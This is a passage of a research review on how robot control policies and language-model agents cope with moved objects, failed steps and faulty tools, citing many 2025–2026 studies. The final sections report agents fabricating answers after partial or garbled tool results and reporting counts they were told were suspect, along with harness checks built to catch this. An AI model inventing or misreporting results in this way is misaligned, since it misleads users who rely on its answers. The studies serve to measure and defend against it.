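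Over four such scenarios, π0.5 scored 95.8% on the pairs it had practised and 38.2% on the swapped pairs. The score gives one point each for the right object, the right skill and completing the task, so a robot that only finds the right object gets 33.3%. Most of the 38.2% therefore comes from recognising objects rather than transferring skills. The training data paired each skill with only one object, so the policy could not tell whether the word "rotate" or the sight of a carrot should trigger the rotation.

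### Moving the objects in the demonstrations

If fixed layouts teach a policy to associate an object with a place, varied layouts should weaken the association. Singh and Kanjilal applied this idea to LIBERO in a November 2026 preprint. They cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching, grasping and carrying, and moved the objects and fixtures to random positions and orientations. They then recalculated the path of the gripper for each phase:

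new gripper pose = new object pose · (old object pose)⁻¹ · old gripper pose

A pose is a position and an orientation, represented as a matrix. The formula preserves the gripper's movement relative to the object. If the demonstrator's gripper came down on a bottle from directly above, it also does so in the new path, wherever the bottle now stands. The researchers joined the phases, ran every new path in the simulator and kept those that completed the task. They also moved tasks to other rooms and tables and collected 20 paraphrases of each instruction. The final training set contained 132,610 paths.

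The inputs to the policy, RageVLA, also differ from those of most VLAs. A vision system lists the objects on the table with their positions, typically accurate to within 3 millimetres. The policy uses this list, the instruction, a description of what is near the gripper and a summary of the main camera image. It has 0.21 billion parameters, about one sixteenth as many as π0.5.

RageVLA averaged 55% on LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests, while earlier VLAs on the leaderboard averaged at most 11%. That 11% is π0.5's average, which includes the disputed 1% score. Replacing the 1% with the 26% from the independent evaluation would raise π0.5's average to about 23%, leaving RageVLA with a smaller but still large advantage.

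The displacement test gives a closer comparison, because Singh and Kanjilal ran both policies themselves on the same 200 episodes at each distance. The two directions, x and y, are the axes of the table:

| Displacement | RageVLA, x | π0.5, x | RageVLA, y | π0.5, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 98.0% | 91.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| 14 cm | 88.0% | 59.5% | 94.0% | 61.0% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 39.5% | 83.5% | 18.5% |
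| 28 cm | 86.5% | 10.5% | 49.5% | 7.0% |
| 35 cm | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |

At 35 centimetres, half of the episodes were impossible for any policy, for example because the object started beyond the arm's reach or the basket was off the table. At 28 centimetres along y, only a tenth were impossible, so RageVLA's drop to 49.5% there is mostly due to the policy itself.

The researchers tested whether RageVLA had only memorised more paths because it was trained on so many layouts. They gave every object on its list the position of another object, but left the camera images correct. In LIBERO's original layouts, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Memorised paths would still have worked there, so the result is good evidence that the policy directs its movements by the positions on the list.

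In the same experiment, the policy usually failed when the list was wrong, even though the images showed where the objects really were. Leaving the list out did no harm in the original layouts, where success stayed at 96.5%, but it reduced success to 69% when objects had swapped places. A confident error in the list is therefore more damaging than no list. The vision system was accurate on new layouts in the simulator, but it learned from the simulator's labels and recognises only LIBERO's object types. A real robot would need another source of labels.

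RageVLA's developers reported all of its scores from a single training seed, so the scores do not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The developers also introduced the new data and the list of positions together, so they can't say how much either would achieve alone. They compared a policy trained on rearranged scenes with a version of π0.5 trained on the original ones.

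Fei and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the data because they fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful paths from varied scenes without redesigning the policy. Its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from camera changes, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The gains were smaller for changed layouts, from 68.7% to 77.6%, and for changed starting poses, from 21.7% to 30.3%.

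RageVLA's weakest results suggest that training has to vary the same property that will change at test time. Its developers moved objects but didn't change their colours or textures. On LIBERO's long tasks with restyled objects, RageVLA succeeded in only 45% of episodes, compared with 92% for π0.5. The larger policy's broad earlier training may have made it more robust to changes in appearance.

Changing a policy's inputs can introduce new problems. Tsagkas and colleagues built a policy that receives the object's location and the name of the skill separately. They hid part of its visual input in half of the training examples to prevent it from choosing a skill by the object's appearance. On the swapped pairs of skills and objects, it scored 91.7%, compared with 38.2% for π0.5. But its location signal was relative to the camera image. When the camera moved in LIBERO-Plus, its success rate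 fell from 88.6% to 9.8%, even with correct object outlines from the simulator.

### Reasoning before each movement

In November 2026, Tang and colleagues instead used Qwen3.8-27B to control a robot arm. Qwen3.8-27B is an openly available language model that can process images and writes out its reasoning before it answers. In each round, the model receives current camera images and a record of the earlier rounds, reasons about the task, and specifies the gripper's next position and orientation. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there.

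The model saw no robot demonstrations during this training. It practised in LIBERO by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, scored 80.6% through the same interface at its highest reasoning setting. On ordinary LIBERO, both are well behind π0.5. The ranking changes in LIBERO-PRO:

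| Change to LIBERO | π0.5 | RageVLA | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% | 74% |
| Restyled objects | 96% | 72% | 60% |
| Reworded instruction | 96% | 93% | 73% |
| Swapped positions | 21% | 59% | 58% |
| New task | 1% or 26% | 52% | 57% |

Tang and colleagues took their results for π0.5 from earlier publications and used the lower figure for new tasks. They attribute this figure to π0.5 carrying out the practised task, but if the model received the old instruction, it may have been following that instruction. The comparison for swapped positions does not have this problem, and it shows the reasoning model scoring about 17 percentage points lower than on ordinary LIBERO and π0.5 scoring 76 points lower.

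RageVLA and the reasoning model have almost the same success rate when object positions are swapped, but only RageVLA trained on rearranged scenes. A policy can therefore cope with moved objects without training on rearranged demonstrations. The reasoning model did benefit from broad data, because it had learned about images, objects and language before it controlled a robot.

Its interface probably also helped. The model specifies where the gripper should go, and other software works out the joint movements. If a bottle has moved, the model has to give different coordinates, but it does not need to have learned a different arm movement. RageVLA's list of positions similarly separates where an object is from how the robot handles it.

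The reasoning model also did better at combining tasks than the policy that failed with the bowl and stove. LIBERO's long tasks include putting a mug on a plate and then putting a chocolate pudding beside it. After training only on the three groups of shorter tasks, the model completed 39.0% of the long ones, up from 0.4% before training.

The model's success depends on how much it reasons, but this reasoning may not be planning. At a low reasoning setting, the model wrote about a quarter as much before each movement, and its success on ordinary LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. However, it had trained only at the high setting, and it might use the extra text to estimate positions from the images rather than to compare possible movements. The researchers did not report results at the low setting on LIBERO-PRO, which could have helped show whether reasoning is what makes the model robust to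 moved objects.

ASPIRE, a system that Singh and Kanjilal discuss, provides stronger evidence for planning. A language model writes a program for each task and can call software that locates objects and plans the arm's path around obstacles. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE has a success rate close to 100% on the position and task changes. But it debugs each program on practice layouts, uses depth measurements that the VLAs lack, and was tested on its own layouts, so its scores are not directly comparable with theirs.

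Both alternatives are slow. In a test of ASPIRE on ten tasks, the two most successful language models needed roughly an hour and $12 to $18 per task to produce a program. On a fast processor, Tang and colleagues' model takes about 4.3 seconds, and occasionally more than 30, to reason about each movement. For a robot that repeats one task at a fixed workstation, π0.5 is faster and more reliable. Whether a planner is worth using depends on how often someone moves the objects and whether the developers could have included those arrangements in the training data.

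## Robot policies after a failed step

A robot will sometimes miss a grasp or knock something over even at a fixed workstation where nobody moves the objects. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such accidents. The researchers ran six robot policies on LIBERO's 130 tasks from the usual starting positions, without disturbing anything, and collected the failed runs. They used a vision-language model to mark when the failure began in each video, and retrieved the arm and object positions from the simulator. They then trained policies on human recoveries and added scenes from the failures that remained. The benchmark contains 2,178 scenes, all resulting from the policies' own mistakes.

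The vision-language model also sorted the scenes into four levels, and human reviewers checked its work. At level 1, nothing important has changed and the robot only has to repeat the action. At level 2, the object has moved or tipped over but is still usable, so the robot needs a different grasp. At level 3, the robot must first put the object back into a usable state. At level 4, something else is in the way, such as a bowl in front of the wine bottle the robot has to pick up.

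Each trial starts from one of these scenes and counts as a recovery if the robot completes the original task within 520 control steps, or 26 seconds. Liu and colleagues ran ten trials per scene, moving the objects by up to 2 centimetres each time. The gripper started open in half the trials and closed in the rest.

They tested four VLAs and two world action models, which build on networks that predict video. They retrained all six on the same LIBERO demonstrations, so the names refer to designs and not to the developers' released models. These are the recovery rates, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks:

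| Policy | Level 1: retry | Level 2: adapt | Level 3: restore the object | Level 4: clear the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.4% | 26.4% | 14.2% | 5.1% |
| π0 | 46.8% | 23.9% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| π0-FAST | 40.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 3.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30.4% | 25.6% | 15.3% | 1.3% |
| Wan2-Policy | 17.8% | 16.3% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15.2% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 0.0% |

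On the standard LIBERO benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of trials and GR00T N1.5 in 86.5%. After a failure, the best policy completes fewer than half of the tasks that require only a second attempt.

The exact figures should be read with some caution. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have identical rates in seven of the sixteen combinations of task group and level, which may be a copying error. The higher levels also have fewer scenes, and within a task group the rates do not always fall as the level rises. The scenes come from failed runs, so the benchmark probably leaves out cases where a policy missed a grasp, tried again and succeeded. The rates may therefore understate how often policies recover from ordinary slips.

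The two world action models had the lowest recovery rates at levels 1 and 2, even though they learn to predict how a scene will change, which might be expected to help. Liu and colleagues point out that these models' recovery rates varied less from task to task, but acknowledge that a policy can get a high consistency score by failing at nearly everything.

### The empty gripper

In one recorded run, the gripper missed a black bowl, but the arm still moved the empty gripper towards the plate. An open-loop sequence would produce this behaviour, and so would a habit chain in which the feel of the fingers closing triggers the carrying movement.

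A long action chunk is unlikely to explain why the robot moved its empty gripper to the plate. The policies in the benchmark normally carry out eight actions between observations, which takes 0.4 seconds. If this robot did the same, it received several images of its empty gripper on the way. The policy may have relied on another cue, such as the closed fingers or the position of the arm. These cues normally accompany a held bowl in successful demonstrations, so a policy can ignore the bowl and still copy the demonstrations accurately. Liu and colleagues did not test which cue the policy used, and they present the run as an example without saying how often this failure occurs.

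A clean demonstration shows a closed gripper above the table and a bowl on the table, but never both at once during the carrying phase. A missed grasp therefore puts the robot in a state that the demonstrations don't include, although each part of the scene appears in them.

A failed step differs from a scene altered at the start. If the bowl is in a new place when the robot begins, the arm has to reach somewhere else, but every later step can still produce its normal result. After a missed grasp, the arm is ready for the second half of the task, but the bowl is still where it was in the first half. The robot has to go back a step, and successful demonstrations contain few examples of this. At levels 3 and 4, it also has to do something that was never part of the task. The arm can also end up in an awkward pose, and the people who demonstrated recoveries sometimes had to straighten it before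 doing anything else.

Repeated attempts after a failed step can make matters worse. Liu and colleagues saved the state of one failed bowl-stacking run every 20 control steps and restarted GR00T N1.5 from each saved state. The policy could still stack the bowls from the two states before the failure, but not from any later state. Across all policies, average success on the object tasks fell from 38.3% before the failure to 5.0% after it.

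When Liu and colleagues increased the number of actions between observations (the chunk length) from 4 to 32, recovery rates fell in all four groups of tasks. Lazzati and colleagues found on the same simulator that longer chunks can make normal execution more reliable, so the chunk length that works best when no step fails may work poorly for recovery.

### A successful step that confuses the next one

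A successful step can also disrupt the next one. In skill chaining, a planner divides a long task into skills, and a separately trained policy carries out each skill. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts a potato in a bowl and then moves the bowl to a cabinet. The second policy has seen only an empty bowl in training, so the potato may make it fail. Teaching the robot to restore the familiar scene would be pointless, because it would have to take the potato out again.

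To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues took 44 single-skill tasks from LIBERO and changed one feature of each scene that had no bearing on the skill. They tested three imitation learners and OpenVLA:

| Policy | Tasks that got worse | Average relative drop in those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BC-ResNet-RNN | 68% | 67% |
| BC-ResNet-T | 66% | 35% |
| BC-ViT-T | 50% | 34% |
| OpenVLA | 66% | 54% |

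A relative drop of 50% means success fell by half, for example from 60% to 30%. The averages leave out every task that stayed the same or improved, so they overstate the typical effect. Some tasks would also get worse by chance. Still, the share of affected tasks and the size of the drop increased when the researchers changed two or three features at once.

The researchers then tested ten chains of three skills. If the skills did not affect one another, three skills that each succeed 80% of the time would complete the chain about 51% of the time. The robot's completion rate was usually well below the rate calculated this way. The researchers returned the arm to a neutral position after every skill, so an awkward pose cannot explain the shortfall.

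The potato can stop a policy from performing a step that is still possible, because the policy's cue for that step is too specific. After the missed bowl, the cue is too general, so the policy goes on to a step that has become pointless. Making a policy less sensitive to changes in its images could therefore help with the potato but make empty transport more likely.

More varied training data did not solve the potato problem in this study. Yang and colleagues replayed the original movements in 1,727 altered versions of the tasks and collected 57,000 successful demonstrations, nearly 30 times as many as before. Average success on the altered scenes rose from 25% to 31% for BC-ResNet-RNN and stayed at 54% for OpenVLA, but it fell from 67% to 54% for BC-ResNet-T and from 74% to 64% for BC-ViT-T. These policies may have been unable to fit such varied images. Fei and colleagues got better results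 when they trained OpenVLA-OFT on varied scenes, so the finding may not apply to newer policies.

### Training on recoveries

If demonstrations lack failed steps, an obvious remedy is to add them. Liu and colleagues had four people demonstrate 3,184 recoveries, starting from 413 failure scenes not used in the test. They mixed the recoveries with the ordinary demonstrations and retrained two policies. GR00T N1.5's average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 23.0% to 25.4% according to the paper's figures for the four task groups, though the paper's text gives a lower starting point of 20.8%.

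Success on ordinary LIBERO hardly changed, going from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, which had almost no room to improve. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning to act from a failed state does not make a policy handle its own failures as they arise. Their benchmark starts the robot after a failure, so it does not test whether a policy can stop a movement it has already begun.

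The mistakes that remained after this training suggest that the policies had not learned to work out what a scene required. They approached a fallen juice container as if it were upright. When a bowl blocked the way to a wine bottle, they reached for the bottle and pushed against the bowl. However, the policies were trained on only about half of the combined data, and only once, so longer training might achieve more. Like DAgger, this training widens the range of states the policy can respond to sensibly, without adding planning.

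### Checking whether the object is in the hand

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, left the policy unchanged and added a program to supervise it. A vision-language model compares recent camera images with the scene at the start of a step and classifies the step as still running, successful or failed. After a failure, the program suspends the policy and starts a recovery skill.

To recover a dropped object, the program moves the arm to a position with a good view, finds the object again, calculates possible grasps and tries one. The arm then lifts, and the program uses the gap between the fingers to check that they are holding something. If they are, the arm carries the object to a point near its destination, and the program checks the grip again before returning control to the policy. With this skill, the arm would not carry an empty gripper to the plate unless the check failed.

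In one simulated test, an object was moved 12 centimetres away after the robot had lifted it. A second simulated test ran ten trials on each of 77 recorded failure scenes, half with the gripper open and half with it closed, as in LIBERO-Recover.

| System | Lifted object displaced (200 episodes) | Recorded failures (770 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 13.0% | 32.1% |
| With the basic recovery skill | 29.0% | 50.0% |
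| After one revision and retry | 70.5% | 73.9% |
| After two revisions and retries | 80.0% | 76.1% |

Between rounds, a vision-language model examined some of the failed episodes and proposed revisions to the skill, such as a different grasp height or more retries. The program then repeated only the episodes that had failed. The last two rows count every episode solved so far, so they are not success rates for a single attempt.

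Extra attempts account for part of the increase. Three independent attempts, each with a 29% chance of success, would solve about 64% of episodes without any revision. But in the displacement test, the first revised skill solved 83 of the 142 episodes (58%) that the basic skill had failed. That is twice the basic skill's success rate over all 200 episodes, so the revision very probably helped. It is less clear how well the revised skill would handle new failures, because the researchers had drawn their lessons from some of the same episodes.

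On a real robot, an operator took the object from the gripper and put it down elsewhere. The policy alone completed 3 of 20 episodes, the basic skill 9, and a revised skill 18. The revision lowered the grasp by 2 centimetres and allowed up to three attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently at the basic skill's rate, at least one of three would succeed in about 17 of 20 episodes, so the extra attempts might explain most of the gain. With only 20 episodes per condition, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

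CarryOn's recovery skill lets the robot respond sensibly in more states. When an object is missing, the robot now searches for it, which works much like an added link in a habit chain. The skill calculates each grasp from the current scene, but it follows a set procedure and does not compare different ways of completing the task. It helps with the failures covered by its original design or its revisions.

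### Returning to a familiar milestone

Some policies generate a future camera image and then choose actions to reach it. After a failed step, such a policy has to generate this image from a scene unlike those in its training, and its actions can become unreliable. In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having the policy generate twelve milestone images before the robot moves, while the scene is still normal. When something goes wrong, their method, B2FF, picks one of these images as a fixed target, and the policy acts towards it while still receiving current camera images.

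A separate network, the selector, chooses which milestone the policy, UD-VLA, should aim for. It considers up to five milestones, from one stage back to four stages ahead, so the robot can go back, retry or skip forward. To train the selector, the researchers took a set of failures, let the policy aim for each possible milestone in turn, and recorded which ones led to success. They did not change UD-VLA.

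In 480 simulated episodes, the researchers shifted the gripper, shifted the object or laid the object on its side, usually around the time of the grasp. UD-VLA alone completed 56.3% of the tasks. Adding B2FF raised this to 74.0% when the researchers told it when the disturbance had occurred, but only to 64.4% when it had to detect the failure from the arm's movements and the state of the gripper. More than half of the gain was lost, evidently because B2FF helped less when it detected the failure at the wrong time.

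Two comparisons help explain the gain. Aiming at real images from earlier in the same episode gave 62.3%, so the robot benefited not only from familiar targets but also from ones it had not yet reached. On the object tasks, the researchers retrained UD-VLA on the recovery attempts using three methods. Success after disturbances fell from 52.5% to between 25.0% and 48.3%, and ordinary performance also fell. B2FF reached 69.2% with the same number of recovery attempts.

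B2FF also completed 61.1% of 90 real-robot trials across three tasks and two kinds of disturbance. With a selector trained only in simulation, it completed 55.6%. The difference is five trials, too few to show that the additional training helped.

B2FF makes predictions, but it does not replan from the failed state. Its selector has learned which milestones tend to work after a failure, which resembles a set of cached values. The chosen image gives the policy a cue it can already follow, so B2FF widens the set of states from which the policy can act. UD-VLA on its own comes closer to replanning, since it predicts a new future from its current observation, but it performed worse. B2FF needs the task to remain possible, the object to be visible and one of the milestones to be useful. It would not help with an obstruction that required a new kind of action.

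### Writing down the intended effect

In *PARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained policies to follow written reasoning that connects each action with its intended effect. In their method, ARC, this text describes the relevant facts, the change that should come next, the action that should produce it, changes to avoid, and progress so far. For a robot picking up a mug, the text might state that the mug is beside the gripper, that the fingers should close, and that the mug should then be in the hand. A vision-language model wrote such text for about 75,000 existing robot demonstrations.

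A policy can learn to ignore text descriptions because it can already predict the demonstrated action from the images and instruction. π0.5 did this at first, and its movements changed little when the text contradicted the scene. The researchers then replaced about 5% of the descriptions with text that called for a different action, and penalised the policy if it still moved as in the demonstration.

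While the robot works, a separate vision-language model writes new reasoning from the current images, about once a second in one of the recorded runs. If the robot fails to grasp a mug, the next description should start from an empty hand, and the policy should receive an instruction to grasp again. The description is also the check on whether the grasp succeeded, and it works only if the model detects that the mug is missing.

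On RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, ARC raised π0.5's success rate from 28.0% to 45.3% and that of Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a world action model, from 36.8% to 48.8%. On 28 real-robot tasks that required reasoning, π0.5 gained 82.2 percentage points. These overall success rates reflect better understanding of instructions and better tracking of long tasks, as well as recovery from failed steps. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe failed actions followed by corrected attempts, but they do not report a separate recovery rate in their main results. The policies with ARC also used a 35-billion-parameter model while running, so the gains did not come only from training on written reasoning.

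ARC comes closer to replanning than the other additions to a VLA, because the model that writes the instructions chooses the next effect from the present state and does not have to continue the current sequence. It is unclear whether the model compares alternatives before choosing. The policy that carries out the instructions still learned its movements from successful demonstrations, so it might lack the movement needed to follow a correct instruction about a fallen container.

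### Learning from failed attempts

*RoboHarness-RL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, to control the robot instead of a vision-language-action model (VLA). The model calls software tools that find objects, suggest grasps, move the gripper to a chosen position, or open and close it. It receives the results of its recent calls and a list of earlier failures with their reported causes.

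The model first learned by imitating successful runs of GPT-6 Astra. It then practised by reinforcement learning, making eight attempts from each starting scene. The reward r depended mainly on whether the attempt completed the task, and each attempt i received an advantage relative to the average of the group:

A(i) = r(i) − average r

If two of the eight attempts succeed and a success earns a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Apart from penalties for invalid calls and a correction for length, every call in an attempt receives the same advantage. So when the robot misses a grasp, changes its approach and succeeds, training reinforces both the miss and the change of approach. But misses are more likely to appear in failed attempts, so their effect should average out over many runs.

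| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 31.2% | 44.0% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 26.4% | 38.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO, moved objects and new tasks | 57.8% | 73.3% |

The RoboTwin figures come from 250 episodes per condition and the LIBERO-PRO figures from 800. The gain carried over to changes in lighting, background, clutter and table height, although the model had practised only in clean RoboTwin scenes.

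Li and colleagues also found that, after reinforcement learning, repetitive calls on RoboTwin fell from about 10% of all calls to under 3%, and the model more often went on to complete a task after a failed action. In one example, both versions made the same error, but the imitation-trained version repeated it and failed, while the other changed its approach and succeeded. The model already retried after imitation training, and reinforcement learning made its retries more likely to differ from the failed attempt. The overall success rates also include episodes in which nothing went wrong, so they do not measure recovery alone.

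These changed attempts could be replanning, but the simpler explanation is that the model learned useful responses to more kinds of failure, including those caused by its own mistakes. It wrote no reasoning before its calls in either training or testing, and it learned from reward which calls worked. Training on reward alone does not rule out planning, since it produced planning in the Sokoban network. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to examine the model's internals or test it on failures unlike any it had practised.

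The training can strengthen a recovery only if the model sometimes produces it. If all eight attempts at a task fail and receive the same reward, every advantage is zero. Li and colleagues dropped tasks on which every attempt failed in two such groups. If a model never moved the bowl away from the wine bottle during training, the task reward could not reinforce that move.

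## Language-model agents when a tool fails

The vision-language model in Li and colleagues' robot experiments acted by calling software tools. Many language-model agents work the same way without a robot, using files, databases and web services. The model writes a request, such as a database query. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs it and adds the result to the text the model receives before its next call. Each result is therefore an intermediate outcome. If an agent looks up a customer's number and then searches for that customer's orders, a wrong number produces a well-formed search for the wrong orders.

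Language-model agents operate in a closed loop, since they receive each tool's result before they act again. But the result doesn't always show that the tool failed. A robot that misses a mug gets an image of its empty hand, whereas an agent that queries a database may get half of a table with no sign that the rest is missing.

### Nine kinds of fault

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately made tools fail. Their agents had eight tools, for reading files, writing files, listing a folder, checking whether a file existed, running shell commands, querying a database, sending web requests and doing arithmetic. The 30 tasks each required a minimum of between two and seven calls. Every task had a known answer and another way to reach it if a tool failed.

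The fault occurred the first time the agent made a particular call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and a retry succeeded half the time. The other six faults were permanent: denied permission, a missing file, required authentication, a program that stopped with an error, garbled output and partial data. Repeating the call never fixed these, so the agent had to find another way to get the answer or report that it could not.

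Four models each completed 525 runs with a fault, each run lasting up to 20 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the final answers against the known correct ones. An answer counted as fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. Two other models that graded the same runs agreed with each other 94% of the time.

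| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

None of these models was among the leading ones when the study came out in November 2026. The Llama models date from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, was the most recent. The ability to recover did not guarantee honesty, since Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated answers more than three times as often.

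The type of fault also made a large difference. These are the results for all four models together:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Authentication required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
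| Program stopped with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Kaynar and colleagues calculate that the type of fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. They conclude that the fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation depends on something else, such as the task or chance.

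### Why half a table misleads more than a refusal

In one run, a file read returned only half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them correctly and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of the correct 48,750. In habit-chain terms, the cue for the next step was present because the rows had the usual format, but the intermediate outcome, a complete table, was missing. An error message contains no rows to add up, so the agent cannot continue in the same way.

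To check that the content of the result caused the fabricated answers, the researchers kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a refusal. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%, so some models fabricate answers even after an unmistakable error.

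The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data probably understates the effect, because in about 100 of the 324 runs the fault never occurred or did not change the data. For example, some calls returned a single row, which could not be shortened.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. When an agent received partial or garbled data, it repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried it once or not at all. Partial data never produces a visible failure, so the low-retry group contains most of the misleading results, and the comparison does not show that retrying reduces fabrication. After refused permissions and authentication errors, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

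Written reasoning helped agents avoid false answers. When the models acted without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so the reasoning seems to have helped agents admit that they lacked an answer rather than find one. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not help with partial data, where an agent that has not noticed the missing rows has no reason to think it is inventing anything.

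The researchers also added a monitor, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave advice after errors and a program checked the final answer. The program looked for the answer's main figures in the tool results and recalculated simple totals. The agent could revise a rejected answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The total of half a table is correct for the rows that the agent received, so the program finds no error when it checks the total against those rows.

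### Withholding suspect results

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found similar faults in working services. Of 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data from another), 11 responded to at least one plausible mistake with a normal-looking but wrong result. Some ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large. Others dropped a mistyped filter value or returned fewer records than requested.

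In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases involving 15 scientific databases. They designed the cases around suspected faults, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. Their agent generally reported visible failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not mention that a list of results might be incomplete.

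Dip and colleagues' main experiment asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue repeated its fault on every call, so asking again did not help. The harness could detect many wrong counts by sending extra queries. For human liver samples, for example, a working catalogue must satisfy

N(human and liver) + N(human and not liver) = N(human)

where N is the number of records returned. If there are 120 human samples, 30 of them from livers, the catalogue should return 30 and 90, which add up to 120. A catalogue that ignores the second condition returns 120 both times. The sum is then 240, so the harness knows that something is wrong without knowing the right answer.

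The researchers compared several uses of this check on seven openly available models. In one, another language model received the results of the check and advised the agent. In another, the harness warned the agent, and the prompt allowed it to answer that the count could not be determined. SilentGuard, the researchers' own method, accepted only counts that passed the check and withheld the rest.

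| Use of the check | Wrong answer | Correct answer | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Advice from another model | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% |
| Warning and permission to give no count | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

When agents were warned but not given permission to withhold a count, 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. They had evidently registered the warning, since their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. When the advising model flagged a count as suspect, the agent reported that count anyway in 77.4% of cases. Silent ingestion cannot explain this, because the agents had been told about the problem. Permission to withhold a count helped a great deal on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

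SilentGuard did not reduce accuracy on fault-free tasks, but it avoided wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. It also misses any fault that leaves the sums consistent. On six new kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

Agents recovered much better when the harness exposed a mistake that they could correct. The researchers tested nine real APIs with documentation in which they had changed the name of one filter. Agents without SilentGuard gave the correct count in 3.5% of runs, compared with 69.5% for agents with it. Nearly all of the benefit came from checking each filter name against the API's published list and rejecting unknown names before the request ran. The agent could then see the previously silent failure and look for the right name.

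The seven open models included Phi-4, Gemma 3, two versions of Llama 4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and most of them were at least a year old. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, 2026 models from the generation before OpenAI's current flagship. Without protection, Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of faulty runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. SilentGuard reduced these rates to 1.4% or less. A plain warning worked best on Sol, reducing its rate to 11.3%. These runs took place on the internal platform of a company that did not release the logs, so outsiders cannot check them.

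### Reasoning about one step and looking further ahead

An agent that notices a problem must still choose what to do next. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents that reason step by step often choose badly because they judge each action by how promising it looks at the time. They represent such an agent as a greedy policy, which always picks the action with the highest immediate score. An agent with explicit lookahead simulates where each action could lead before choosing.

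Most of their experiments used knowledge graphs, networks of facts in which an agent answers a question by following links. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, it must follow one link from the film to the director and another from the director to the birthplace. Every question came with part of the graph that contained a correct path, and the links always worked. This removed the uncertainty of real tools, so the researchers could compare ways of choosing an action.

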